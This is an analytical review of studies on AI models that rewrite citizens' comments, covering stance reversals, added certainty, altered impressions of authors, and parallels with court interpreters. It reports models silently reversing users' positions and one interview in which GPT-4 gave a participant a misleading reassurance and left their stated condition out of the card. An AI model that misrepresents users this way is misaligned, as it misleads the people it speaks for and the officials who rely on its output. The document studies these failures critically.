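Stance is easier to check than overall meaning, because a post about a contested topic usually supports one side. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues had nine models improve Twitter posts and draft new ones from one-sentence arguments, on 13 topics in all. They told the models to write two or three sentences and to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". Depending on the prompt, the models had to improve a post, polish it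 or make it more engaging.

To score stance, the researchers collected human texts that annotators had labelled as for or against each topic. They averaged the embeddings of each group, which gave one reference point for support, *f*, and another for opposition, *a*. A post with embedding *v* then scored

exp(cos(v, f)/T) / [exp(cos(v, f)/T) + exp(cos(v, a)/T)],

where cos is cosine similarity and *T* is a constant that controls how sharply the score responds to differences. A score near 1 means that the post resembles the supporters' texts, and a score near 0 means that it resembles the opponents'. The researchers combined the scores from five embedding models and gave more weight to the more accurate ones. The combined score put human-written Twitter posts on the correct side 86.6% of the time, though only 81.6% of the time for feminism.

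The models changed stance systematically. When Gemma-3-12b improved Twitter posts, it moved the average score towards support for feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, and both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. It moved posts about atheism towards opposition. Most of the other models showed similar patterns. In one example, a feminist wrote wryly that wanting a better world "makes me ugly". Llama-3.1-8b replaced the irony with a proud declaration that being an advocate for equality makes the writer "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

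Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models to write their own statements about each topic. The stance of these statements correlated at 0.41 with the direction in which the models moved people's posts. If the relationship is linear, a model's stated opinion accounts for about 17% of the variation in its editing bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17). On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but moved people's posts against it. So an organiser can't test a rewriter for bias just by asking for its opinions.

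The main analysis leaves out every post that changed sides, because users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted their view. That makes sense for social media, but participants in a consultation can't reject a rewrite made after they submit their comment, so these reversals may be the most important result for consultations. The appendix gives the rates for each model. These are the figures for Gemma-3-12b and GPT-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

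| Topic | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | GPT: against to for | GPT: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

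GPT-5.6-luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, but by this measure it still turned nearly one in five posts against feminism into support.

The true rates are probably lower. The researchers started only with posts whose stance their classifier had identified correctly, but they could not filter the rewrites in the same way, so some apparent reversals will be classification errors. Random errors would not produce a gap as large as 60.8% against 0.4%, but a systematic error might explain part of it. For example, if opponents of feminism on Twitter tend to be ruder than supporters, removing the insults from an opponent's post could lead the classifier to label it supportive even though it still opposes feminism. Human readers could settle this, and Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend involving them in future work.

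Some of the reversals are obvious. One post cheered on another user with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder", and Llama-3.1-8b rewrote it to praise that user's courage with the hashtag "#ProChoice". Another post mocked a United Nations message about ice cracking in summer, with the words "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral-3-8b's rewrite treated the alarm as sincere, dropped the hashtag that showed the sarcasm, and added "#ClimateAction". The required length may have contributed, because a model must add something to turn a one-line post into two or three sentences. A sarcastic comment to a consultation would face the same risk.

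The researchers also modelled what happens when people read one another's edited posts. In their model, each person repeatedly averages their original opinion, which has weight λ, with the AI-shifted opinions they see around them. If the AI moves every opinion a fraction 1 − *m* of the way towards some fixed point, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the average opinion eventually moves by (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)] times the AI's initial shift. With λ = 0.2 and *m* = 0.8, that is about 2.2 times. In simulations of a real Twitter network in which 60% of users edited their posts with Gemma, the highest multiplier was 8.9. This feedback could occur on a platform like Polis if a rewriter edited statements before other participants voted on them, but not when people write to a ministry and never see one another's comments.

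### From "may" to "is"

A rewriter can also preserve a participant's position but make them sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues measured this in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), using 397 sentences that reported scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased both sets, rewrote the scientific sentences as news for *The New York Times*, and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

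GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each original or its rewrite expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. To check these judgements, the researchers had 129 people compare pairs from a set of 240. The people often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But GPT-5.4-mini's judgements correlated better with the average human judgement (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34). It is therefore reasonable to use GPT-5.4-mini to compare models over hundreds of sentences, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular rewrite is faithful.

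Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38–64% of the scientific sentences and 24–38% of the medical ones. Rewriting as news changed 44–75%, and simplifying for patients changed 13–27%. Most models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for something on the scan, and Qwen3-8b's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

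Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain scientific sentences, but lowered the certainty of only 20–50% of the most certain ones. A rewrite is therefore more likely to change how certain a participant sounds if they write "maybe a van?" than if they demand a van. Scientists choose their hedges carefully, whereas a resident may write "maybe" only to be polite. Removing the word treats it as politeness, even though the resident may have been unsure.

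The changes can also accumulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences when it paraphrased them once, and of 40% after it had paraphrased its own output five times. The scientific sentences changed little after the first paraphrase. The accumulation is relevant to consultation systems that pass a comment through several models in turn, although the experiment repeated one task with one model. Larger models also changed certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 55.7% of the news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano.

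Belem and colleagues then added three instructions to the prompt, one after another. These are the average results for paraphrases of scientific findings.

| Prompt | Paraphrases that raised certainty |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 26.7% |
| Plus: keep the meaning | 25.8% |
| Plus: add no unsupported content | 24.6% |
| Plus: keep the same certainty | 19.4% |

Telling the models to keep the meaning made almost no difference. Mentioning certainty in the instructions helped more. With all three instructions, the models raised and lowered certainty about equally often, but they still changed it in 40.1% of paraphrases (down from 50.6%) and 41.9% of news rewrites (down from 64.3%). These errors may partly cancel out when an organiser averages over many comments, but each affected comment still misstates how certain its writer was. Organisers would probably get better results by naming the features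 that matter, such as hedges and first-hand experience, than by asking for faithfulness in general, but they should still check the rewrites.

### How rewritten authors come across

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs of at least 100 words on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's paragraph, their bullet points or just a number showing how much they agreed. The writers could edit this version. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved.

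Readers rated the AI-assisted writers 7.8 points more confident and their paragraphs 23.4 points more informative on scales from 0 to 100. They also thought the writers were better educated and more likely to be native English speakers. These figures include cases where the model had only a number or some bullet points to work from. But even when the model had the full paragraph and was told to rewrite it at the same length, ratings changed by an average of 4.8 points over 20 scales, compared with 10.5 points when it had only the number.

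A follow-up study tested a 113-word instruction telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance. AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models were expanding bullet points, which gave them more freedom than rewriting would have.

The AI versions changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Writers who had seemed less confident than 90% of the others gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who had seemed more confident than 90% gained only 2.6. Part of this gap may be chance, because only about ten readers rated each paragraph. Some of the lowest-rated writers will have had unusually harsh readers and would have scored better with new ones even if their text were unchanged. Röttger and colleagues did not analyse non-fluent writers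 separately, and everyone in the study could write 100 words on a political question. Organisers still have reason to expect larger changes when someone writes less well.

A study of online discussions about autism adds little, though it seems closer to the question. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) had small models rewrite 2,120 sentences from Reddit, once in the voice of an autistic person and once in the voice of a non-autistic person, while keeping the meaning. Both versions were more positive than the originals, by about 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, and one model made up content. But another model often returned only the words "Rewritten Sentence:", and two more produced headings or descriptions of the task. A neutral heading scores as more positive than the angry sentence it replaces, so part of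 the measured shift may come from these failed outputs rather than from how models treat autistic people's writing.

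## Rewriting that the author can check

An organiser could show each participant their rewritten comment and ask them to approve it. Participants know better than any annotator what they meant, and they can delete a reason they never held. But people can approve a text that doesn't match what they meant, just as heavy AI users in the essay trial were satisfied with essays that didn't sound like them.

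### Sentences from initials

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys muscle control. Some people with ALS type by looking at keys on a screen while a camera tracks their eyes, usually at ten words a minute or fewer. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2022) tried to speed this up in *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* by having a language model guess a whole sentence from the first letter of each word.

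The letters "iipitb" could stand for "it is playing in the backyard" or "it is pouring in the bay". The model generates 128 possible sentences from the letters and what the other person just said. Software discards any that don't match the letters, ranks the rest by how often the model produced them and shows the top five. A contraction counts as two letters, so "can" and "can't" have different abbreviations.

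In tests on existing dialogues, the best models included the exact sentence among their five guesses for 48–77% of replies, depending on the dataset. Accuracy fell by about half when the model did not see the previous line of the conversation. Newer models would probably do better.

The letters also provide a safeguard that comment rewriting lacks. Each word must match a letter the user typed, so the model can't add a clause about pollution or public savings, though it can still choose the wrong word. In one test, the intended reply was that the economy had been "stagnant" for a while, and the model offered "slowing", "sluggish", "strong", "slow" and "suffering". A user would probably notice "strong", which reverses the meaning, but might settle for "sluggish". The model also tended to replace names with more common ones. It expanded the letters for "I'm from Canada, originally" into "I'm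 from California, originally", and did not offer Canada.

Cai and colleagues think the main risk is an expansion that seriously misrepresents the speaker, for example about their health. They also warn that an expansion that is slightly off can convey the right content but leave the speaker feeling less autonomous and less like themselves. They recommend offering several options and asking the user to confirm one before the device speaks it.

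Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023) built these steps into a system called SpeakFaster, described in *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication*. If none of the five sentences is right, the user can spell out part of a word, or select an incorrect word in a nearly correct sentence to see alternatives that start with the same letter. The user can always type words in full instead.

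Two men with ALS tested the system. One typed scripted sentences at 6.5 words a minute, compared with 4.1 on his usual keyboard, and the other reached 10.4, compared with 8.1. But the first man needed an average of 12.7 seconds to check the options and choose a sentence in scripted conversations, and 21.2 seconds in unscripted ones, while a single keypress took him 3.5 to 5 seconds. When he asked for an alternative to a wrong word, the model offered the one he wanted 58% of the time in scripted conversations and 21% in unscripted ones, when he was speaking for himself. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between his vocabulary and the training text.

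Because the conversations were scripted, the researchers had a record of exactly what each user meant to write, which a consultation never has. In a separate test, 19 people without disabilities entered scripted lines on a phone. Their word error rates with SpeakFaster averaged 2.5% in one group and 2.9% in the other, not significantly different from their rates with an ordinary keyboard. This suggests that people who know exactly which sentence they want rarely accept a different one.

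Someone composing a sentence as they go may be more willing to compromise. The researchers measured speed and effort, but not whether users felt the sentences were their own, so a user who accepted "sluggish" to avoid another ten seconds of searching would have counted as a success.

### Revised software requirements

Software developers often ask future users to describe what they need, which many users find hard. Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, tested whether GPT-4o could help. They asked 26 software engineering students and professionals in Germany to write five requirements each for a new programming tool, in the form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". GPT-4o revised all 130 for clarity and completeness, using details such as the writer's age, education and experience. The writers then compared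 each revision with their original.

Participants compared the revisions with the originals on readability, reasoning, lack of ambiguity and match with the writer's intent. On each of these, every participant's median rating was at least "equal", and most were "better". Match with intent improved slightly less than the other three. Twenty of the 26 participants said that none of their revisions had lost an important detail. In the open comments, participants mentioned lost meaning or focus nine times and over-elaborate or needlessly complex phrasing three times.

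This is good evidence that people welcome clearer versions of their own statements, but weaker evidence about how they respond to reasons the model adds. Because the format made everyone state a benefit after "so that", the model never had to supply a missing reason. The instruction to make the requirements complete also gave the model more freedom than a rewriter should have.

The survey's question about additions was also one-sided. Participants were asked whether a revision had introduced anything they considered important but had not stated, and they said yes for 43% of the revisions. Mircea and colleagues interpret this as the model bringing out knowledge that people had left unspoken. But participants would also answer yes if the draft had just persuaded them that they wanted the added feature. The survey had no matching question about unwanted additions, which participants could report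 only as factual or logical errors or in the open comments.

Participants reported such errors in seven revisions. The ten most experienced reported them in six of their 50 revisions (12%), and the 16 less experienced in one of their 80 (1.3%). Mircea and colleagues suggest that experienced users were better at noticing errors. If so, the less experienced participants probably missed several. Experienced users may also have written more technical requirements, which would give the model more chances to make errors.

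### Petitions drafted from a short description

Publishing a text under your own name is a more consequential way of approving it than rating it in a survey. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions to study the tool's effects.

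The United States, Britain and Canada got full access to the tool eleven weeks before Australia. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect as

(after − before in countries with the tool) − (after − before in Australia).

This works if all four countries would have followed similar trends without the tool, as they had before its launch.

Access to the tool added about 54 words to the median petition, previously 110 words long, and made petitions more alike. Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions, and the average score for writing quality rose from 2.73 before the tool to 3.43 after it. This is a large effect, equal to 0.96 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Unlike the main analysis, this comparison did not use Australia as a control, so the general spread of ChatGPT may explain some of the rise.

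The better-written petitions did not attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. Petitions with higher writing scores were more likely to receive a comment before the tool, but this relationship disappeared or reversed slightly afterwards. Writing quality also became a weaker predictor of whether a petition reached ten signatures. One possible explanation is that good writing used to be a sign of a committed author, and the tool made everyone's writing similarly polished.

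Corpus and colleagues suggest three reasons for the lack of improvement. The drafts may have had little substance, readers may have suspected AI use, or petition writers may have felt less ownership and shared their petitions less. The study can't show which is right, though petition titles became slightly less concrete, which fits the first explanation.

The researchers also report that the odds of receiving a comment fell by 25% from the first petition to the second for people who gained access to the tool in between, and by about 18% for people who had no access either time. The difference between these declines could be due to chance, so they are poor evidence that the tool made outcomes worse.

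The study shows organisers that authors may publish drafts that strangers find well written and persuasive, yet gain no more support. It doesn't show whether the drafts said what their authors meant, because the researchers didn't ask the authors.

### Values written up by an interviewer

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes *moral graph elicitation*, a method that gave participants much more opportunity to correct the model. GPT-4 interviews people about how an AI should answer a difficult question, then writes a "values card" for each person, with a title, a short summary and a list of what they pay attention to when making such a choice. If someone begins with a slogan, the model may ask for a story from their own life or about a person they admire.

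The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions, which came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do homework, and someone asking about the weapons used in the January 6 riot. The interview produced a card for 97% of participants, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process.

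GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. Their votes linked the cards into a "moral graph", and 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes this 89% as endorsing the value that others had voted wiser than theirs. That is a stronger claim, because someone can accept the result of a vote as fair and still prefer their own view. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants and that they don't know by how much.

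The paper includes the full transcript of one interview, in which the participant began by calling abortion murder. After several questions about the participant's life and faith, GPT-4 wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant agreed only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging people in other religions would violate the participant's own faith.

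GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, and asked again. The participant said no. GPT-4 then asked about the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT, and the participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked the participant for submitting the value, and the transcript shows no revised card.

The participant had read the card closely and stated the same condition three times, but the only card in the transcript contains neither that condition nor the participant's opposition to abortion. GPT-4's reassurance was also misleading, because the researchers intended to combine everyone's cards into a guide for training AI models. Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success in finding the personal value behind an ideological statement. An organiser who counted the interview as a confirmed comment would misreport someone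 who had objected clearly.

A different problem arose when the software classified a participant's new card as expressing the same value as an existing one. It then showed the participant the existing card instead of the one written from their interview. The study ended with 85 distinct cards. If everyone who completed an interview contributed one card, about four in five participants ended up with a card from somebody else's interview.

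When asked about these merged cards, 95% of participants felt well represented. The matches may have been accurate, or the cards may have been general enough to suit almost anyone. In another part of the study, participants saw cards written for three different questions and chose the ones they thought would be wise for their own question. They chose 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of the cards written for the other two. The researchers see this as a sign that the values apply broadly, but it could also mean that the cards were vague. Still, participants passed over most of the cards, so they weren't approving everything they saw.

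### What approval can show

A participant who approves an added reason may recognise it as one they already held, adopt it on seeing it, or accept it because it reads well. In the São Paulo street-lighting example, a resident worried about speeding cars might still approve the request for lamps.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of added reasons that participants already held, *h* the chance that they approve a reason they held, and *n* the chance that they approve one they did not hold. Among the approved reasons, the share that participants already held is

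*hp* / [*hp* + *n*(1 − *p*)].

Suppose that participants already held half of the added reasons and approve 95% of those.

| Chance of approving a reason not held | Added reasons approved | Approved reasons already held |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.5% | 90% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 66% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 51% |

In these examples, the approval rate is highest where approval is the weakest evidence that participants already held the added reasons. But the rate can also be high because the rewriter is good. If participants already held 97% of the added reasons and approved only 10% of the others, the approval rate would again be about 92%. An organiser who knows only that 92% of participants approved can't tell these situations apart.

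The middle row may be the most realistic, since Liu and colleagues' crowdworkers accepted nearly half of the decoy readings. But they were judging other people's sentences, and authors should be better at judging their own.

Checking a rewrite may be hardest for non-fluent participants. The learner who wrote that people are "drag" to buy a product may not know English well enough to see that "compelled" is stronger than "drawn". Longer text also takes more effort to check. In the phone test of SpeakFaster, people took about two seconds to select a phrase of one or two words and more than twice as long for phrases of eight words or more. The Grand Débat models tended to lengthen short comments, so people who wrote little because reading and writing are hard for them could have the most new text to check, and they would have to write again to object to it.

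### When the rewrite is closer to what someone meant

Supporters of rewriting can reply that the original comment is an imperfect record too. A person who types eight words a minute will leave things out, and someone writing in a second language may drop a reason because they can't phrase it. If they feel that a fuller version finally expresses what they meant, an organiser has no good reason to prefer the original. Refusing to count their approval would be patronising.

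The studies give this some support. Participants in the requirements study said 35% of the revisions helped them understand their own needs, and people in the values study reported a clearer idea of what mattered to them. But neither study focused on people who struggle to write. Mircea and colleagues say that their participants were used to technical language and structured reasoning, and that results might differ for patients or older people.

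A reason that someone adopts after seeing a draft can also be sincere. People often change their minds in a good discussion, and a participant who now believes that later buses would help people keep their jobs is entitled to say so. Such reasons become a problem when an organiser counts them.

Suppose 1,000 residents ask for later buses without saying why. An AI model rewrites every comment to give employment as the reason, and 900 residents approve the new text. The organiser could then report that 900 residents are worried about jobs. If the model had added safety instead, perhaps 900 would have approved that too. The residents who approved may honestly agree with the text, but the model determined which concern appears in the report.

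### Separating recognition from persuasion

Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking people about possible reasons before they see a rewrite. A week before the consultation, participants would rate how much each of ten reasons matters to them. They would then write their comments, and a rewriter would add one of the ten reasons, chosen at random, to each comment. Participants would decide whether to approve the result, then rate the reasons again a week later.

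| Mattered before | Approved in the rewrite | Matters a week later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The participant recognised the reason |
| No | Yes | Yes | The participant adopted it |
| No | Yes | No | The participant accepted the wording or missed the addition |

The first list of reasons might influence people, and some would change their ratings anyway, so a second group should rate the reasons twice without seeing a rewrite. To test whether fluency matters, the researchers could give some participants the added reason in plain words and others a more fluent version. They should tell everyone about the experiment afterwards and remove the planted reasons before officials see the comments.

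The study would need to include people with limited literacy, people writing in a second language and people with aphasia. Some should have the option to hear the rewrite read aloud or see it in their first language, to test whether this helps them notice what the AI added.

Organisers can make approval more informative without running an experiment. They can ask "Why do you want this?" before showing a draft, and accept a spoken answer or none at all. They can highlight each addition and leave it out unless the participant chooses to include it, so someone who is tired or unsure doesn't approve it by default. They can record whether each reason came from the participant or from a suggestion the participant accepted, so officials can count the two separately.

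## Court interpreters who change how a witness sounds

Court interpreters, like AI rewriters, have to restate someone's words without adding anything. A witness who testifies through an interpreter usually doesn't know enough English to check the translation, but the jury judges them by it. Since the 1980s, linguists have recorded interpreted hearings and compared witnesses' answers with the translations. They have also played different translations to mock jurors (people who act as jurors in an experiment) to measure how interpreters' changes affect listeners, and one study measured the effect on the verdict.

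### Speech that sounds unsure

A *hedge*, such as "I think" or "sort of", weakens a claim. A *hesitation* is a pause or a filler such as "uh". A *discourse marker*, such as "well" or "so", signals how a remark relates to what came before or how the speaker means it.

For *The Power of Language* (1978), Conley, O'Barr and Lind taped more than 150 hours of criminal trials in North Carolina. Poor and less educated witnesses tended to hedge and hesitate often, use polite forms such as "sir", speak in a questioning tone and overuse intensifiers such as "definitely". Women did so more often than men. The researchers called this the "powerless" style. Asked how long they waited for an ambulance, a witness using this style might say "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes," while one using the "powerful" style would say "Twenty minutes."

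Actors then recorded one witness's testimony in both styles, and 96 students each heard one recording. The woman's powerless version had 22 hedges and 73 hesitations, compared with 2 and 13 in the powerful one. The students rated the witness on a scale from −5 to +5.

| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
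| Truthful | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

Every rating was lower for the powerless style. The recordings changed all the features at once, so they can't show which ones lowered the ratings. Conley and colleagues also treat the two versions as giving the same information, which is not quite right. "It seems like it was about twenty minutes" is an estimate, so a listener has some reason to rely on it less than on "twenty minutes". It is harder to justify rating the witness as less intelligent for saying it.

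In a second experiment, which is closer to added coherence, students heard a witness give either connected answers or short fragments that a lawyer had to draw out with more questions. Undergraduates rated the male witness's competence at 1.58 when his answers were connected and −0.29 when they were fragmented, but showed no such preference for the female witness. Conley and colleagues think that listeners took long answers as a sign that the lawyer trusted the witness. A written comment has no lawyer to give that impression, so an AI rewriter that joins a resident's fragments may have less effect.

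### What interpreters add and remove

In *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses' testimonies?* (2002), Hale found that interpreters in Spanish-English proceedings tended to translate the content of answers accurately but constantly altered their style, "either favourably or detrimentally". A later book gives details from 17 Australian court cases and 1,379 answers, and Hale summarises the results in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*. The English versions had considerably more hesitations and grammatical errors than the Spanish originals, but considerably fewer hedges, repetitions, fillers and discourse markers. Some interpreters consistently added features of powerless speech, some consistently removed them, and others did both with no clear pattern.

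*The Bilingual Courtroom*, by Berk-Seligson, was the first major study based on recordings of court interpreters. It draws on seven months of observation in US federal, state and municipal courts and 114 hours of taped proceedings with 18 interpreters. A closer analysis of 27 witnesses found that interpreters tended to add features of powerless speech. When a defendant was asked what kind of house it was and replied "Es una casa chica" ("It's a small house"), the interpreter said, "Well, it's a small house." The added "well" makes it sound as if the defendant had to think about the answer.

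Changes can also help a witness. The Open University course *Exploring languages and cultures* gives the example of an interpreter who turns "No" into "No, sir". Berk-Seligson thinks interpreters make most of these changes without noticing, because they worry about vocabulary and give little thought to tone.

Some interpreters also add reasons that the witness didn't give. The linguists Mason and Stewart analysed an exchange from the O.J. Simpson trial, which Hale reproduces. A lawyer suggested that the witness Rosa Lopez had not made a flight reservation. Lopez answered in Spanish, "No, but I am going to do it as soon as I leave here," and added that she was not going to speak to anyone at one in the morning. The interpreter left out the "No" and said that Lopez couldn't call at that hour "because the airlines are closed at that time."

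Parts of Lopez's answer are inaudible on the recording, so she may have given that reason herself. If she didn't, the interpreter added a sensible reason to a statement that had none, as the Grand Débat models did. The interpreter's version did not make Lopez look better overall. Mason and Stewart point out that it left out her "No", which made an answer that had conceded the lawyer's point sound evasive.

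Time pressure explains only part of this. Hale also gave 11 interpreters written answers to translate. Most had university training, and many had been Hale's own students. According to Angermeyer's (2005) review of Hale's book *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*, they still left out many features of powerless speech, such as repetitions and hedges. They seem to have cut these as clutter, much as a language model does in a fluency edit.

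### How mock jurors respond

Berk-Seligson tested hedges separately from the other features. Mock jurors heard Spanish testimony full of hedges, followed by an English version that either kept or omitted them. Those whose English version kept the hedges rated the witness significantly lower. Among jurors who knew Spanish, the ratings did not differ significantly, perhaps because they listened to the witness rather than the interpreter.

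When the interpreter kept the witness's polite forms, by contrast, jurors found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy. Yet polite forms were part of the powerless style that had lowered ratings in the North Carolina experiment. The most likely explanation is that hedges and hesitations caused that drop, and the polite forms did no harm or even helped a little. An AI rewriter that removes both "please" and "maybe" from a comment could therefore make its author seem ruder and more certain.

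Hale compared several versions of testimony from four witnesses. Spanish speakers rated the original recordings, and English speakers rated the interpreters' actual translations, a polished version without powerless features, and an unpolished one that copied the witness's style as closely as possible. The polished version got the best ratings for credibility, competence and intelligence. Three of the four interpreters improved their witness's ratings, especially for credibility. The fourth, who added hesitations and bad grammar, lowered them.

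The unpolished version got almost the same ratings as the original Spanish. This is the most useful result for anyone designing a rewriter, because it suggests that a faithful restatement can give listeners roughly the same impression as the speaker's own words. But the result comes from only four witnesses and one pair of languages, and Angermeyer criticises the book for drawing conclusions from differences in frequency without testing their statistical significance.

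In *Well…ah…*, Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues (2000) asked Hispanic mock jurors for a verdict after they heard a prosecution witness testify in English, or in Spanish through an interpreter. Among jurors who heard the interpreted testimony, 47% convicted the defendant when it contained no hedges or hesitations, compared with 34% when it did. An interpreter who tidied this witness's speech could therefore have made a conviction more likely.

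The effect of hesitation also depended reliably on the juror's dominant language. A juror who knows Spanish can hear the witness hesitate whatever the interpreter does. An official who reads only the rewritten comments is like a juror who knows no Spanish, because neither can compare the new version with the original.

More recent mock trials in Sydney, reported in 2024, are consistent with this research but don't replicate it. Eight professional interpreters, four working from Mandarin and four from Spanish, translated a defendant's testimony in a drug case. Almost none of the jurors knew either language. Trained assessors gave the Mandarin interpreters higher average marks, 75% against 64%, but the jurors had more doubts about the accuracy of the Mandarin translations. The difference in jurors' doubts disappeared once the researchers accounted for how good each interpreter's English was.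 People who couldn't check the translation apparently judged its accuracy by its fluency.

The Sydney researchers did not vary hedges or hesitations separately, so their trials neither confirm nor contradict the 47% and 34% figures. Listeners also do not always prefer native-sounding speech. In *Interpreting accent in the courtroom*, mock jurors rated a witness as more credible, honest, trustworthy and persuasive when the interpreter had a foreign accent, contrary to earlier research.

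### When only the written record survives

Jurors can see the witness, but in asylum cases the people who decide may have only a document. *The multiple roles of interpreters in asylum hearings in Italy* (Amato and Gallai, 2024) describes how one official questions the applicant through an interpreter and writes a report in Italian. The interpreter translates the report aloud for the applicant, who then signs it. A four-member commission decides the case from that report and the official's account. The official, the interpreter and the applicant all shape the report, but it presents the statements as the applicant's alone.

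The applicant can ask for corrections before signing the report. But the interpreter who dropped a hedge during the interview may drop it again when reading the report back. The interpreter may also restore the hedge out of habit, and the applicant would then approve a sentence that isn't in the report.

In *Pragmatic clues to inference in asylum interpreting* (2026), Gallai examined a simulated interview with a Nigerian survivor of trafficking and sorted the interpreter's handling of discourse markers into three types. If an applicant says, "Well, I went with her," a *close rendition* keeps the "well," a *zero rendition* leaves it out, and an *expanded rendition* adds something.

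| Type | Possible translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Close | "Well, I went with her." | Keeps a hint of reluctance |
| Zero | "I went with her." | Sounds like a plain fact |
| Expanded | "So I went with her." | Makes going a result of whatever came before |

The last version adds coherence with a two-letter word. In a trafficking case, it could matter a great deal whether the applicant went reluctantly or because of a promise she had just described.

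Gallai found that zero renditions, where the interpreter left words untranslated, obscured the applicant's attitude and weakened the official's questions. Some expanded renditions, where the interpreter added to the original, made the answer fit the institution's view of the case. Others restored some closeness between the speakers but blurred who had said what. The study used a single simulated interview, so it can show how these changes work but not how common they are. Gallai's earlier study of eight interviews with Nigerian applicants, *Forensic Linguistics in Italy* (2025), also found that interpreters' use of discourse markers mostly hindered the questioning.

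Shehadeh, a school student in Manchester, reports a more dramatic claim in a 2026 blog post for the Refugee Law Initiative, after contacting two immigration practitioners, an interpreter and a professional standards body. One practitioner described an applicant who gave the same account at two hearings and appeared coherent at one and inconsistent at the other. Only the interpreter had changed, but the inconsistency was recorded as the applicant's. This is one practitioner's report, told second-hand, with no recording to check it against, but it is plausible given how much Hale's interpreters differed.

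Shehadeh also gives a smaller example, in which an interpreter translated the Arabic word "bab" as "gate" when the applicant meant "door". The mistake prolonged the case. The interpreter in the post said that interpreters put fluency ahead of precision because they don't have time for both.

### A duty not to improve testimony

Professional rules forbid most of these changes. NAJIT (2011), the American association of court interpreters, states in its code of ethics that "All hedges, false starts and repetitions should be conveyed", although the translation should also sound natural. Hewitt's *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary* requires interpreters to preserve the speaker's style and to translate every statement, even if it is rambling, incoherent or an apparent slip. Queensland Courts' *Guideline working with interpreters in courts and tribunals*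 puts the duty of accuracy before any duty to the party that hired the interpreter.

Hewitt's reason is that fairness requires an interpreter to put a witness in the same position as someone who speaks English. When an English-speaking witness says "I think it was him, maybe", the court hears the "maybe", so it should also hear it when a witness says the same thing in Spanish.

Lequeu and colleagues also appeal to fairness, but they want a uniform style for every comment. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a consultation can rewrite everyone's comments, while a court translates only some witnesses and would give them an advantage over the rest by polishing their answers. The remaining problem is that fluent participants can choose their own reasons and degree of certainty, while the rewriter chooses for the others.

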